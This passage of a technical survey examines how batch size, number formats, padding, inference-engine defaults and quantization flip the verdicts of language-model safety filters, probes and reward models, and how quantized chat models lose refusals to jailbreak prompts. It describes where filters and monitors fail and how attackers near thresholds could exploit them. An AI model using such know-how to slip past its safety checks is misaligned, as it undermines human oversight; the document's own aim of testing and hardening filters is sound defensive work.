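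A language model mostly computes long sums, because each output of a typical layer is the sum of hundreds or thousands of products. A GPU has many arithmetic units that can share this work. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to compute such a sum. One routine adds the products from first to last. Another splits the sum into parts, adds up each part separately and then combines the subtotals. Which routine is faster depends on the sizes of the matrices, so numerical libraries use those sizes to select one.

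### How other people's messages affect a score

Servers usually collect waiting requests into a batch, because a GPU can process 32 messages together much faster than one after another. The batch size is one of the matrix dimensions, so it affects which routine runs. The GPU may therefore add the numbers for a message in a different order when the message arrives alone than when it arrives with 31 others.

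Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) concludes that outputs vary because the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it. Willison (2025) quotes this conclusion in a note of the same title. Horace He expects the same of models that run on ordinary processors. Many engineers used to think that a GPU's parallel units finished in an unpredictable order, so that even an identical calculation could give varying results. He tested this by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were bit-for-bit identical.

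*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* proposes batch invariance as the remedy, meaning that an input's result does not depend on the size or contents of the batch it is processed in. A routine has this property if it always adds up a message's numbers in the same order. In one test, a model set to choose the most probable token at every step received 1,000 identical requests. It gave 80 different replies with ordinary routines and one with batch-invariant routines.

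This kind of variation is easier to test for than true randomness, since a tester can reproduce it by fixing the batch shape, software and chip. But testers can infer little about other shapes from a test at one shape. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's scores on texts processed alone and in batches, using bf16. Batching changed the gap between the two leading candidates in more than half of cases with texts of 256 tokens, but changed nothing with texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, the gap changed in batches of 8 and 16 but not in batches of 32. A team that tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that its filter was batch-invariant.

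The number format has a much more regular effect. In the same experiments, the smallest nonzero change was 8 times larger in bf16 than in fp16, and 8,192 times larger in fp16 than in fp32, as expected from the formats' digit counts. Over 32,640 decisions, batching changed the model's preferred next token 320 times in bf16, 45 times in fp16 and never in fp32.

Moving to another chip can change the scores even if the batch stays the same. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that libraries select different routines on different GPUs. The matrix-multiplication units also round differently from one GPU generation to the next, in ways NVIDIA doesn't document.

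### What 180 classifiers did

Most research on this problem concerns generated text, where one changed token can alter everything after it. A classifier may run the model only once, so it could be much more stable. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) tested this at Amazon with 180 text classifiers. They trained four designs in three sizes on five public datasets of reviews, news and emotional messages, with three random seeds for each combination.

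One design was BERT, an older language model, with an added output for each label. Two others predicted a word that stood for the label. The last, which the researchers call fully generative, was based on GPT-2. It calculated how probable the whole text would be under each label and picked the label that made the text most probable.

The researchers kept each model's weights and test texts fixed and compared its predictions under different serving settings. Repeating a run with identical settings always gave identical scores, so any difference had to come from the settings. They excluded 22 models that did little better than guessing, because a model that gives every text the same label looks perfectly stable.

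Kasa and colleagues distinguish changes to a model's input from changes to how the model runs. Before the model runs, software converts the text to token numbers, assigns position numbers and adds padding (filler tokens that make all the messages in a batch equally long). If two servers prepare the same input but do the arithmetic differently, their scores differ only because of rounding, but if they prepare different inputs, their scores may be far apart.

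| What changed | Part affected | Labels changed, average | Labels changed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of padding | input | 10.3% | 67.1% |
| Number format | execution | 1.6% | 40.4% |
| GPU with fp32 to CPU with 8-bit integers | execution | 1.5% | 38.6% |
| Batch size | execution | 0.02% | 5.2% |

In fp32, changing the batch shape changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons, and probabilities moved by less than 0.001 percentage points. In bf16, changing it moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between labels. The text with the largest shift kept its label, which can happen with several labels because the leading one can lose most of its probability and still lead. A filter with a fixed threshold is less protected against such shifts, because a score between 0 and 1 that moves by more than 0.5 must cross a threshold of 0.5.

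### Padding and position numbers

Padding had the largest effect because it changes the positions GPT-2 assigns to the real tokens. If the server pads a six-token message on the left, the message occupies positions 2 to 7 (counting from 0) when the total length is 8, and positions 122 to 127 when it is 128. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding of the token there, so the same text produces a different input to the model.

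Many servers pad each batch only to the length of its longest message. If padding affects a model's output, the verdict on a short message can depend on whether someone else sent a long one at the same time. Padding changed about 20% of labels in the two GPT-2 designs, but none in 176,778 comparisons in the two designs that padded on the right, which keeps the real tokens in their positions.

Rounding mostly affects close decisions, but padding also changed confident ones. Among predictions with a wide gap between the two leading labels, padding changed 51 of 46,006 two-label decisions and 312 of 74,745 decisions with more than two labels. Switching the number format or device changed none of 3.65 million predictions with equally wide gaps.

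Numbering the real tokens from zero, regardless of padding, solved the problem. With models trained and served this way, no labels changed in 25,986 comparisons. Restoring the old numbering changed 5,769 labels, which confirmed the cause and showed that the test could detect it.

However, the correction has to match the numbering used in training. Models trained with one numbering and served with the other lost up to 9.9 points of accuracy. In a separate experiment with fine-tuned GPT-2 models, the correction almost eliminated flips, but 5 of 15 models began to give every text the same label. A team that measured only the flip rate would have missed this failure.

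Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which depend only on the distance between tokens. Qwen3 uses them, and its labels did not change in any of 29,463 comparisons, even with padding on the left. Filters built on such models should avoid this fault as long as the software ignores the padding and reads the score from the correct token.

Other accidental changes to the input can look like hardware effects. Cooper and colleagues found that the prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, GPUs whose outputs should have matched gave different outputs on up to 37.6% of prompts. Holding the date constant removed this difference.

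### Moving from a GPU to an 8-bit CPU service

Companies often move a finished classifier from an expensive GPU to a cheaper CPU and store its numbers as 8-bit integers at the same time. In Kasa and colleagues' tests, doing both changed about 0.3% of labels for the BERT classifier, 2% for each of the two designs that predict a label word, and 5.6% for the fully generative one. In the worst single model, 39% of labels changed.

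The 8-bit arithmetic appears to be the main cause. In a smaller test, changing only the device altered no labels in 128 comparisons each for BERT and GPT-2. Four-bit formats, covered in the next section, discard more information.

Some 8-bit methods also let messages in a batch influence each other. Software uses a scale to convert numbers to integers, and a dynamic method calculates that scale from the range of values in the whole batch. An unusually large value in one message then makes the rounding coarser for all the others. With batches of 256, changing only the other messages altered 14 of 384 labels from the GPT-2 classifier. Fixing the scale in advance eliminated the effect.

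None of the 180 models was a safety filter, and the main experiments used one type of GPU and one type of CPU, so the percentages don't reliably predict how a particular filter will behave. The explanations for padding and shared scales should apply to filters much better, because they follow from how the calculations work.

### When a verdict cannot flip

Changes in execution mostly affect close decisions, as a short calculation shows. Suppose first that a classifier picks the label with the highest logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits in the reference, and suppose that no logit moves by more than ε in the deployed version.

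In the worst case, the leading logit falls by ε and a rival rises by ε, which shrinks the gap g by 2ε. If g > 2ε, the label can't change. Kasa and colleagues prove the same result for probabilities, replacing g with the gap in probability and ε with the total probability that moves between labels.

With a fixed threshold, only one of the two quantities can move. As before, r is the reference score, d the deployed score and t the threshold. If the reference blocks a message and the score moves by less than r − t, then d is still above t, so the deployed filter also blocks. The same reasoning, with t − r, covers messages that the reference allows. In both cases:

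no flip if |d − r| < |r − t|

The right-hand side is the margin. The factor of 2 is gone because the threshold is fixed. For two labels and a threshold of 0.5, the two conditions are the same, because the labels' probabilities are p and 1 − p, and the gap between them is twice the distance from p to 0.5.

The right condition for equivalence depends on the decision the filter makes. In Kasa and colleagues' tests, moving from fp32 to bf16 changed about 1% of labels, 3.1% of decisions based on fixed thresholds, and 12.7% of the entries in lists of the top-scoring 1% of texts. If a moderation team uses scores to decide which messages a person reviews first, its review queue could change substantially even if few labels do.

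Measuring margins in probabilities can also be misleading. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times in varying batches on four types of accelerator. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved the most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The underlying logits moved by similar amounts across the whole range.

With two options, converting logits to probabilities multiplies a small change in the gap between the logits by about p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one option. If the gap changes by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.1 points. A threshold of 0.99 is no safer, because scores near it also need to move less to cross it. Logits therefore give a fairer comparison of margins at different thresholds.

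Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's results fit the margin condition well. In one fp16 run, batching changed 62 of 32,640 next-token choices, all among the 4.3% where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart.

The condition is less useful for predicting flips, because a team has to know in advance how far scores can move, and they may move further in service than they did in testing. Kasa and colleagues found that all 375 bf16 flips in one experiment satisfied the condition, as any flip must. But to catch 95% of those flips from the margin alone, they would have had to flag every text whose top two probabilities were less than 0.46 apart.

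Long messages need wider margins in a fully generative classifier because it adds up one log-probability per token. If each log-probability can move by ε, the total for a text of L tokens can move by Lε, so a stable label requires a gap of more than 2Lε between the two labels' totals. When the researchers lengthened the same 256 film reviews from 32 to 256 tokens, bf16 label flips rose from 2 to 7.

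### Probes are stable until the text changes

A probe reads a model's internal activations, so rounding errors in them affect it directly. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on the activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri then compared each probe's classifications of the same examples across batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and across the number formats fp32, bf16 and fp16.

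When probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. When the models ran in fp32 and only the batch size varied, no verdicts changed in 201,960 evaluations, including those on generated text.

Verdicts differed more often between runs once the models began generating text, with 2.8% differing by the 20th token. Khatri found that only 0.15% of verdicts changed when both runs had produced the same tokens, but 12.9% changed when the text had diverged. In the diverged cases, a rounding error had changed a token and the model had continued from it, so the probe was reading different text. In bf16, changing the batch size caused the two runs to produce different tokens in 25% of cases by the 20th token.

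Average accuracy showed little of this change. At the 20th token it moved by only 0.31 percentage points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. The flips largely cancelled out, with 6,671 going one way and 6,813 the other.

The probes detected spam and classified the sentiment of film reviews. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they have thinner margins, as they must classify harder examples and keep false alarms rare. Production servers also use larger and more irregular batches than these tests did.

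Gemma 3 failed in a different way. In fp16, some of its activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and the calculation returned "not a number". Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, testing whether that value is at least 0.5 gives false, so a filter that blocks only when the test is true would allow any message with this score. The filter should check for invalid scores and handle them separately.

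### Filters that read or write generated text

Khatri's results affect how a team should test a filter that reads a chatbot's replies. If the team generates new replies for each version of the filter, the chatbot may write something different the second time, and a verdict that correctly changes with the text will look like a flip. The team should save the replies once and give both versions the same text. For a probe, it should also rerun the monitored model on the saved text in both the reference and deployed configurations.

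In live service, the chatbot's replies will still vary with server load. Even if the deployed filter agrees with its reference on every text, it can block the reply to a prompt at one time and allow the reply to the same prompt when the load is different, because the chatbot generated different text. Only making the chatbot deterministic would prevent this.

If a filter writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the same instability affects the reasoning. If each token has a 0.19% chance of changing with the batch, as in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's fp16 run, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 reasoning tokens changes is 1 − 0.9981⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The verdict will change much less often than that, since different reasoning can lead to the same conclusion. But the margin of the final verdict word no longer guarantees that the verdict stays the same,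 because that guarantee requires both versions to have generated the same text up to that point.

Once two generated texts diverge, they rarely match again for long. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through a Llama model, first individually and then in varying batches. The two replies to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. A team that wants to use a reasoning filter should therefore measure the flip rate on complete runs rather than infer it from the stability of single tokens.

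### Different inference engines

An inference engine is the program that loads a model and runs it for users. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular engines against a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They used the same weights, prompts and GPU, processed one request at a time, and always chose the most probable token.

In the most extreme case, a small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference and 61.9% with the engine Ollama. The two gave different answers to 27.4% of the problems. The same model's measured vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training, varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

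Hidden default settings caused the largest differences. Ollama added a start-of-text token that the prompts didn't need, and removing it raised the DeepSeek model's mathematics score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised repeated words by default, and turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points. A repetition penalty could be especially harmful in a filter whose instructions contain the verdict words, because the penalty makes words that have already appeared less likely.

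Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected the defaults. Some engines reuse stored results for the beginning of a prompt, which changes how the remaining calculation is divided. LMDeploy chose arbitrarily between tokens with equal scores, while the reference always chose the token with the lower ID. None of these features consistently helped or harmed accuracy.

The study measured models that write long answers, so its figures probably overstate the effect on a filter that runs once and returns a score. The hidden defaults still matter for any filter based on a language model, since a default that adds even one token changes the input. Comparing the exact tokens that reach the model and printing every decoding setting would reveal most of these faults before anyone examines the arithmetic.

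Published evaluations often omit this information. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 recent papers that ran open models locally without sharing code, and only 36% of them named the engine. A company that adopts a filter based on a paper that doesn't name the engine doesn't know the full reference specification.

### Remedies and their costs

For a small filter, the simplest remedy is to run everything in fp32. This prevented all batch-related flips in the experiments by Khatri and by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, who estimate that it roughly doubles memory and compute. Scores can still differ slightly between GPUs, so a verdict very close to the threshold could change.

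Batch-invariant routines remove the effect of batch size even in bf16, but estimates of how much they slow processing vary. In Thinking Machines' own test, a job that took 26 seconds with ordinary routines took 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant ones. Kasa and colleagues measured almost no slowdown for single messages and 1.3 to 1.5 times the usual delay for large batches.

Gond and colleagues found a much larger slowdown on a busy server. The batch-invariant matrix multiplication ran 63% slower than the standard one at its peak. With ten ordinary requests in progress, the server produced 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh raised this to 931. But if the eleventh request needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell to 415. A small classifier on its own server avoids this particular problem because every request needs the same treatment.

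Switching to batch-invariant routines also causes a one-time change in the scores. In one of Kasa and colleagues' bf16 tests, the switch altered 2 of 64 labels. The team should therefore evaluate the reference with the same routines it plans to deploy.

Making results identical across different GPUs is harder. Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, stores weights in bf16 but does the arithmetic in fp32. It avoids the special matrix units and uses only basic operations whose rounding is defined by a public standard. It also fixes the order of additions based on the problem size, not the GPU. In seven test cases, its matrix multiplications gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

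In tests of whole models, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs with ordinary bf16. With ReproFuse, only one problem did so across all 12 combinations of model and test. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier system that also calculates in fp32.

ReproFuse doesn't cover attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, so scores can still differ between GPUs. The gap between the leading logits was identical on two of the GPUs at 98.4% of positions, but the newest GPU matched them at only 9.6%. The differences were tiny, so ReproFuse may be enough for a filter that has to reproduce verdicts, but it isn't yet enough for one that has to reproduce identical scores.

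LLM-42, Gond and colleagues' system for models that write text, generates tokens with the fast routines, then recalculates a block of them in a batch of fixed shape before releasing them. If a token differs, the system discards everything from that token on and resumes after the last match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The system checks only requests that require reproducible text, so a server could use it for a reasoning filter but not for ordinary chat. It works within one type of GPU and doesn't make results match across different types.

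A filter that returns a single score can use a simpler form of recalculation. The deployed version quickly scores every message, and the server sends only those with scores close to the decision threshold to the reference configuration, whose result is final. Kasa and colleagues tested this with a sentiment classifier. The fast version used bf16 and batches of 32, while the reference used fp32 and processed one message at a time. They chose the cutoffs on one set of texts and tested them on 1,274 others.

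For decisions based on the top label, the server had to recalculate 22.5% of texts and caught all 44 flips. For a fixed threshold of 0.8, it recalculated only 4% and caught 18 of 21 flips, which would have reduced the flip rate from about 1.6% to 0.2%. The researchers warn that other teams shouldn't copy the cutoffs, because the first set contained too few flips to choose them reliably.

A team that only needs to block everything the reference blocks can accept every block from the fast version and recalculate only the messages that score slightly below the threshold. The team first has to make sure both versions receive identical inputs, because padding or an extra token can change the decision even on a message that scores far from the threshold, and recalculating only borderline messages would miss that change.

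## Quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory and often runs faster. It changes the numbers deliberately, whereas the rounding differences in the previous section are side effects of choosing a chip or a batch size. A team that quantizes a filter has to find out how many verdicts quantization changes and on which messages.

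### Rounding a group of weights

Four bits can encode only 16 values, but a model's weights vary widely in size. Software therefore divides each layer's weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale, which is the distance between neighbouring values that the group's quantized weights can take.

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) describes a typical procedure. The software finds the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs, and divides it by 7.5 to get the scale. It then divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number, and limits the result to between −8 and 7. It stores these whole numbers and multiplies them by the scale when the model runs.

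Suppose a group contains the four weights below (real groups often have 32 to 256). The largest is 0.30, so the scale is 0.30 / 7.5 = 0.04.

| Weight | Divided by 0.04 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| −0.11 | −2.75 | −3 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 0.07 | 1.75 | 2 | 0.08 | +0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

One large weight makes the grid coarser for the whole group. If the first weight were 1.20, the scale would be 0.16. The third and fourth weights would then both become zero, and −0.11 would become −0.16. Smaller groups limit this error but need more scales. A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights add half a bit per weight, so many "4-bit" models use about 4.5 bits per weight.

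Quantization errors in the weights are the same for every request, unlike the batch effects in the previous section, so a team can study them offline, one converted file at a time.

### The main methods

The procedure above is called round-to-nearest. It needs no data and takes little time. NF4 also has 16 values per group, but spaces them more closely near zero, where most weights lie. FP4 uses the values of a tiny floating-point format. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) points out that the popular library bitsandbytes uses FP4 by default for 4-bit loading, and NF4 only on request. Two teams that both describe their filter as "loaded in 4-bit" may therefore be running different filters.

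GPTQ runs sample texts through the model and chooses the rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. It accepts larger errors in individual weights if they cancel in the output. AWQ uses sample texts to find the weights that matter most, which it then protects from rounding. With either method, reproducing the deployed filter requires the sample texts as well as the original model.

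Compressing the attention cache leaves the model's weights unchanged. The cache stores two vectors per token from each layer, called a key and a value, which the model uses to process later tokens. In long conversations, these vectors take up most of the memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) explain in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that storing them in 8, 4 or fewer bits adds rounding error to every later attention calculation. The software computes new vectors for each message, so the errors differ between messages.

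### Reward models, the closest well-measured case

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Companies use these models to train chatbots and to choose among candidate answers. Like filters, they turn text into a score, but the decision usually comes from comparing two scores.

Shewale and colleagues quantized eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each 4-bit version with its bf16 original on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. Quantization changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of the decisions. The table gives the share of decisions that changed in the six models from one developer.

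| Model | NF4 | FP4 | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 6.8% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 3.6% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

These changes could have almost no effect on accuracy. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model moved to NF4, its accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 119 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. McNemar's test, a standard comparison of two versions' errors, correctly showed no evidence that one version made more errors than the other (p = 1.00), but it does not measure whether their decisions agree.

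GPTQ did worse than round-to-nearest on the same model, even though its output error was only about a third as large in the layers the researchers checked. GPTQ's objective doesn't depend on which decisions are close, so a smaller average error doesn't guarantee fewer flips.

The flip rate also varied across the benchmark, from low single digits on easy chat to 12 to 13% on deliberately deceptive pairs. In a further test, the reward models had to pick the one correct solution to a mathematics problem from four, where another model had written the three wrong ones to be persuasive. The smallest model chose a wrong solution 5.9% of the time in bf16 and 10.5% after round-to-nearest. NF4 made one family of models easier to fool and another harder. A flip rate measured on ordinary text could therefore be a poor predictor of how well a quantized filter resists people trying to get past it.

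### How likely a decision is to flip

Shewale and colleagues model quantization as random noise added to the difference between two scores. Let m be that difference in the reference. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and follows a normal distribution. A decision flips when the noise has the opposite sign to m and is larger, which happens with probability

Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the two scores differ by half a σ, the probability is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. At a difference of two σ it is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Anyone can estimate σ without labels by running both versions on the same pairs and taking the standard deviation of the change.

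The formula describes quite well where flips happen. In every combination of reward model and method, at least 89% of the flips had |m| below 2σ. The formula also explains why small models are more fragile. With NF4, |m| was below 2σ for 24.9% of the smallest Qwen model's decisions, compared with 7.0% for the largest Qwen model.

The formula is less good at predicting the number of flips. It overestimated the number in all 30 combinations, typically by 20 to 45%, and the researchers do not explain why. For a reward model, these errors were at least conservative.

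But the formula predicted too few flips in two of six cases for judges, which are chat models that read two answers and write "A" or "B". The margin here was the difference between the logits of the two letters. The largest error was for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model quantized with round-to-nearest, where the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip and 37.6% did. Some of these decisions flipped at margins of three to five σ, where the formula predicts almost no flips. This judge was weak to begin with, and the two judges with 7 billion parameters flipped on at most 8% of pairs. But many safety filters also write their verdicts as words, so a margin of a few σ may not prevent flips in them.

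Counting flips directly is often more accurate than using the formula. When Shewale and colleagues counted flips on 200 sample pairs, their estimate of the flip rate on other pairs from the same benchmark was off by about 1 percentage point on average, while the formula's was off by 2.4. When the sample came from a different dataset, the count was off by 3.4 points and the formula by 0.6 or 1.1, depending on the dataset sampled. The formula transfers better because it uses the margins of the new data. A filter team can therefore count flips on its own traffic while that traffic is stable, and use the formula with the new margins when the mix of messages changes.

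### From pairs of answers to a threshold

A filter's flip rate depends on how many messages score close to its threshold. The estimate below is an inference from Shewale and colleagues' model, not one of their results.

Suppose quantization raises a message's score by a small amount ε. The verdict changes only if the reference score was less than ε below the threshold t. The share of messages in that strip is about f(t) × ε, where f(t) is the density of reference scores at the threshold, meaning the share of messages per unit of score. If the score falls instead, the strip lies just above the threshold and has about the same size. Averaging over all the messages gives

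flip rate ≈ f(t) × average of |ε|

Suppose the density is 0.05 per unit, so about 0.5% of messages score within a band 0.1 wide at the threshold. If the noise is normal with σ = 0.1, the average of |ε| is about 0.8σ, or 0.08. The flip rate is then 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004, or 0.4%. The earlier service, with ten million messages a day, would have 40,000 flips a day.

The estimate assumes that the density hardly changes within a few σ of the threshold, and that the noise there is typical. A single flip rate can mislead because the rate can differ between groups of users. If one group's messages are ten times as likely to score near the threshold, its flip rate will be about 4% with the same quantized model. Attackers who keep rewording a blocked request would probably be such a group.

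Research on image classifiers supports the assumption behind the estimate. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) found that flips were concentrated in the 20% of images on which a classifier's two leading labels had been closest before quantization.

Quantization can also push most scores in one direction, rather than adding noise that averages zero. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes two models that listen to telephone calls in Tamil and decide whether a speaker has finished. The smaller model lost 4 points of accuracy under a static 8-bit method, which fixes the range of the activations in advance from sample recordings. But its AUC, which measures only how well the scores rank the cases, barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.899. Most of the loss came from a shift in the scores relative to the decision boundary, so choosing a new threshold might have repaired it.

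The larger model lost 12.8 points, and its AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.792, a drop that changing the threshold cannot reverse. According to the paper, this happened because 256 sample recordings didn't cover the full range of the larger model's activations. A dynamic method, which sets the range as the model runs, caused almost no loss, so the fixed scales that keep messages in a batch from affecting each other can reduce performance.

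A team that moves the threshold should choose the value at which the filter's decisions best match the reference's, not the value that gives the highest accuracy, and should choose it using text that isn't in the final test.

### What researchers have measured on safety filters

There is little direct evidence on quantized filters. The studies below report accuracy or similar averages for a filter before and after compression, but not flip rates, so they give only a lower bound on how many verdicts changed.

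The best-known example is Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a version of *Llama Guard* that Meta released for phones in 2024. It takes up 0.4 gigabytes instead of 2.8. Its developers used 4-bit weights and trained the model with the rounding in place so that it could adapt to the lost precision. They also removed a quarter of its layers, narrowed the rest, cut the output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to the 20 used in its verdicts, and trained it to imitate an 8-billion-parameter version.

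In English, the small model did slightly better than the uncompressed one. Its F1 score was 0.904 against 0.899, and it wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless messages against 9.0%. For eight other languages, Fedorov and colleagues' table shows an equal or higher F1 score in four and a lower false-positive rate in none, although they say the small model did better in five. The false-positive rate rose from 1.2% to 7.2% in French and from 6.0% to 13.5% in German.

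If both models saw the same messages, these gaps mean that they gave different verdicts on at least 6% of the harmless French messages and 7.5% of the harmless German ones. Quantization may not have caused the difference, because the developers made so many other changes at once that the phone version is closer to a new filter than to a copy. Whatever the cause, a test in English alone would have missed it.

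*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison for an image filter, in which only the attention cache changed, from its usual precision to 4 bits. The paper calls the loss of accuracy slight. That is fair for the main test set, but accuracy changed much more on some of the smaller sets, each devoted to one kind of image.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy with 4-bit cache |
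|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T (ten categories) | 0.920 | 0.913 |
| Weapons | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| People with guns | 0.726 | 0.687 |
| Cigarettes | 0.970 | 0.878 |
| Hanging | 0.822 | 0.777 |
| Violence | 0.886 | 0.831 |
| Sexual images | 0.951 | 0.925 |

The improvement on the weapons set amounts to one image out of 89, while the drop on the cigarette set amounts to about 36 out of 395. SafeVision's policy puts weapons and cigarettes in the same category, so even a report broken down by policy category could have hidden the loss. The filter's time per image fell only from 0.313 to 0.305 seconds, which hardly seems worth the loss in accuracy.

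Quantizing to 8 bits can also make a safety filter less accurate. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested several small safety classifiers meant for ordinary processors, including a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The Qwen model's macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for the separate classes, was 0.503 at full precision and 0.467 with 8-bit weights. The paper reports the lower score next to the model's speed because both were measured on the 8-bit version. Product pages that combine the accuracy of one version with the speed of another are misleading, because no version that can be deployed has both.

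These results and those for the 8-bit text classifiers in the previous section suggest that quantization changes some filters very little and others a lot. They also suggest that nobody can yet predict which from the method and the number of bits, so a team has to compare its own filter before and after quantization.

### Refusals by quantized chat models

There is much more research on whether quantized chatbots still refuse harmful requests. A chatbot refuses in the text of its reply rather than through a separate filter, so a change in an early word can change whether it refuses. The percentages from this research therefore don't apply to filters that return a score. They are more relevant to filters that are chat models following a written policy, and they also show that general measures of quality can badly miss a change in one behaviour.

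In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) measured the quality of ordinary answers and the share of harmful requests refused for 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, quality stayed about the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The 68-point drop occurred in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model quantized with GPTQ, whose score on one quality measure rose by 8.5 points.

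Kadadekar paired every quality measure with every safety measure, and in all 36 pairs the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. Language models judged the answers, which is a weakness, but all ten cases remained when a second judge scored the answers. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found something similar in medicine, where the model that best kept its accuracy on one examination at 4 bits lost the most refusals.

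The number of bits alone doesn't determine the result. Seven of Kadadekar's ten cases came from the 11 models quantized with AWQ or GPTQ. None came from the six models in Q4_K_M, a roughly 4-bit format popular on laptops, although Kadadekar rejected one of those six on other grounds.

Measuring refusals also adds errors. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) gave eight small chat models 520 harmful requests each. A program that looks for typical refusal phrases recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits, but an estimate corrected with human labels put the drop at 3.6 points.

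### Is quantization more than noise?

If rounding error acts like random noise, any disturbance of the same size should have a similar effect. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using round-to-nearest quantization with groups of 64.

Two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts in bf16 but only 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, where Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. It produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%, according to an automatic judge that tended to undercount harm. The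 third model showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then replaced the rounding error with errors of the same size, either random numbers or the real error with its values shuffled. Individual replacements shifted compliance by up to several points either way, but on average they had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the direction of the change. Halving the real error still lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, although the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The direction of each change therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, not their size.

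Quantization error in a filter may not behave like random noise, because each converted file has a fixed pattern of errors that can shift the scores of a whole class of similar messages in the same direction. A team should therefore measure both the average and the spread of the score change for each kind of message, and repeat the comparison for every new file. A result for one 4-bit build is weak evidence about another, since Q4_K_M left both of Kaya's affected models unchanged.

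Kaya's 8-bit copies are a useful control. Their overall rates of harmful replies didn't change significantly, but the label still changed for 3.0 to 10.1% of requests when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens. Kaya treats these changes as background, which makes sense in a study of whether quantization makes a model less safe overall. They would count as flips in an equivalence test of a filter that writes out its reasoning.

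### Cache compression and hidden thresholds

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed the attention caches of 11 chat models, ranging from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and counted how often each model then complied with requests it had originally refused. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of these requests. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%, so an operator monitoring perplexity would have missed the change in refusals.

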